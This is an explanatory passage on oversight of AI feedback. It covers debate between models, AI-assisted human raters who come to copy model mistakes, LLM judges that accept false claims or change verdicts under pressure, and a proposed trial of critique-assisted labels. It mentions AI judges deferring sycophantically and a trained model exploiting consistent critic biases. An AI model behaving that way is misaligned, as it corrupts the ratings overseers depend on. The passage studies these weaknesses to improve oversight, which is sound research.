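In a debate, two models defend different answers and a person judges. Exposing the other's mistakes helps each model win, so the rater should see objections to both answers. For the Suez pair, the model defending A might cite a page that mentions 1859, and the model defending B could reply that the page gives 1859 as the year construction began.

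Jain and colleagues tested a simple version of this. Raters saw two full arguments from the assistant, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Raters followed wrong verdicts no more often than they would have without help, but they also gained nothing from right ones. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored both arguments. Neither side could reply to the other, so in the Suez example the rater would have seen the misleading page but not the reply that explains it.

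Earlier trials also had mixed results. McAleese and colleagues cite research in which judges of a reading task were more accurate when the debating models were more persuasive. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, cite a 2022 paper by Parrish and others titled "Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions". Jain and colleagues conclude from such trials that debate helps only when the debaters have knowledge that the judge lacks.

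Many of these experiments created that gap by having judges answer questions about stories they had not read. A rater who can search the web has more access to the facts than those judges had, but if she has only three minutes to check a long document, she can't read most of it. Debate might then help her, provided each side must quote the document and can answer the other's quotations. Jain and colleagues' experiment didn't test this.

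### When raters repeat the model's mistakes

The study by Shi, Christ and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the DxHF screen, is the largest recent test of assistance. It covers 3,957 questions from eight datasets, including questions about facts, lies told by models and unsafe plans by AI agents. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements, and the human verdict was usually the majority or most common answer of three raters.

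Some raters worked without help. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but without the model's confidence. In a third condition, Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit these and answer the rest.

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the pattern of mistakes changed much more. Accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's list of answers and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions.

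| Human accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions Sonnet got wrong, list of answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong, smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On questions the models got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's list and 11.5 points with Gemini's smaller questions. Raters' answers had therefore become more like the models' answers. The share of all questions on which raters corrected Sonnet's mistakes fell from 12.7% to about 7% when they had its list. This drop matters most when a company uses human ratings to find its model's mistakes.

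The list of answers was supposed to prevent this by giving raters alternatives. But when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in one dataset and 16% in another. Choosing at random from three answers would have been right 33% of the time. Raters couldn't see which answer the model ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Wrong answers that the model ranks highly may also seem plausible to people, or the reasons for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive than those for the right one.

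In a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in answers to 96% of the smaller questions and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. The raters therefore mostly reviewed finished answers, like the people who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues.

The researchers call these comparisons observational and say they don't establish that assistance caused the differences. They also classified questions by whether each model answered correctly when working alone, but that answer sometimes differed from the advice raters saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping raters. Results also varied by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while Sonnet's list lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions.

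Keeping human and AI judgements separate and choosing between them afterwards avoids this influence, but it improves accuracy only if somebody can tell which one to trust. Choosing perfectly between unassisted raters and Sonnet would have given the right answer 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and judge. On average, even the best selection rule for each was 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources. The earlier *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items in that study.

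### Replacing raters with AI judges

A company could also use a language model as the rater, which removes human haste but not the influence of earlier judgements. Wu repeated the experiment with swapped choices on fifteen AI judges. Each judge chose between two answers and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

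The judges had an advantage over Wu's human participants because the judges' original choices and reasons were still in the text they were processing. When Wu had the judges make their original choice without giving reasons, four accepted the false account significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still almost never accepted it, so not all models have this weakness.

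In another test, Wu described the judge's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider. Across thirteen judges, the median rate at which they switched was 91.4%. Wu left out two judges because of a coding error. A judge might reasonably change its choice between two nearly equal answers, but Wu had offered no new argument. A company that uses such judges should at least keep its staff's opinions out of the prompt.

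Earlier scores can also influence AI judges. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts didn't mention earlier attempts, some said only that the text was a revision, and others also gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers chose this score at random from below 4, the acceptance threshold, so it gave no information about the text.

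Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the full set of details than when they saw none. Scores fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but barely fell for two of the Llama models. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, by contrast, estimates moved with the number. GPT-4.1 may have responded to being told that the text had failed before. The attempt number appeared along with the score, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

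The same paper tests GPT-4.1 on 441 business messages that people had sorted into three categories. On messages that an earlier classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time when it was not shown the classifier's label and 11.3% of the time when it was. On messages the classifier had got right, showing GPT-4.1 a false earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

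A warning to ignore earlier scores and labels prevented the drop in accuracy on this second group of messages, but it didn't reduce the effect on the one summary the researchers tested it on. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop on that summary from 0.43 to 0.63 points. The researchers recommend leaving irrelevant earlier judgements out of the prompt, which is easier than getting a model to disregard them.

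### A trial of assistance on preference labels

Finding more errors doesn't guarantee better preference labels. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary said that soldiers had taken a girl's mother, when they had taken her father. A rater with access to critiques marked this as a critical error, then gave the summary 7 out of 7. The rater may have misread the scale, but the error did not lower the score.

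More often, critiques lowered scores. Raters gave the model's summaries an average of 5.6 out of 7 without critiques and 4.9 with them. But a preference depends on the difference between two answers, so if critiques take 0.7 points off both, the rater still chooses the same one. If critiques point out more faults in long answers because those contain more claims, they will push raters towards short answers, whether or not those are better.

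A useful trial would use answer pairs whose gold labels are based on verified facts rather than other raters' votes. Researchers would randomly assign raters to work without help or to see one of three kinds of help: quoted evidence on the disputed facts, objections to both answers, or a verdict with an explanation. Another group would work without help but get as much extra time as the assistance takes, because otherwise any gain might come only from spending longer on each label.

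The pairs should include some where the critic is right, some where it invents a flaw and some where it misses a real one. Asking a random half of the raters in each group for a provisional choice before they see any help would show how often the critic changes a wrong choice to a right one, or a right choice to a wrong one. The researchers should also compare majority votes, because critiques could make individual raters more accurate but also make their mistakes more alike.

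A study needs about 1,250 independent labels per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75% accuracy, and more if each rater contributes many labels. Measuring the harm from wrong critiques takes another 1,250 labels per group, all from pairs on which the critic is wrong. If the critic is wrong on one pair in ten, a random sample would need 12,500 labels per group to include that many, so researchers should add extra pairs of this kind and adjust for them when calculating overall accuracy.

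The last step would be to train a reward model and then a language model on each group's labels. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare models trained with and without critiques, but they considered it too expensive. They warn that critics can remove some human biases but add consistent new ones, which a model could learn to exploit during training. The final answers should therefore be checked against an answer key or by experts who have not seen the critic's comments, since raters using the same critic would probably miss the same errors.
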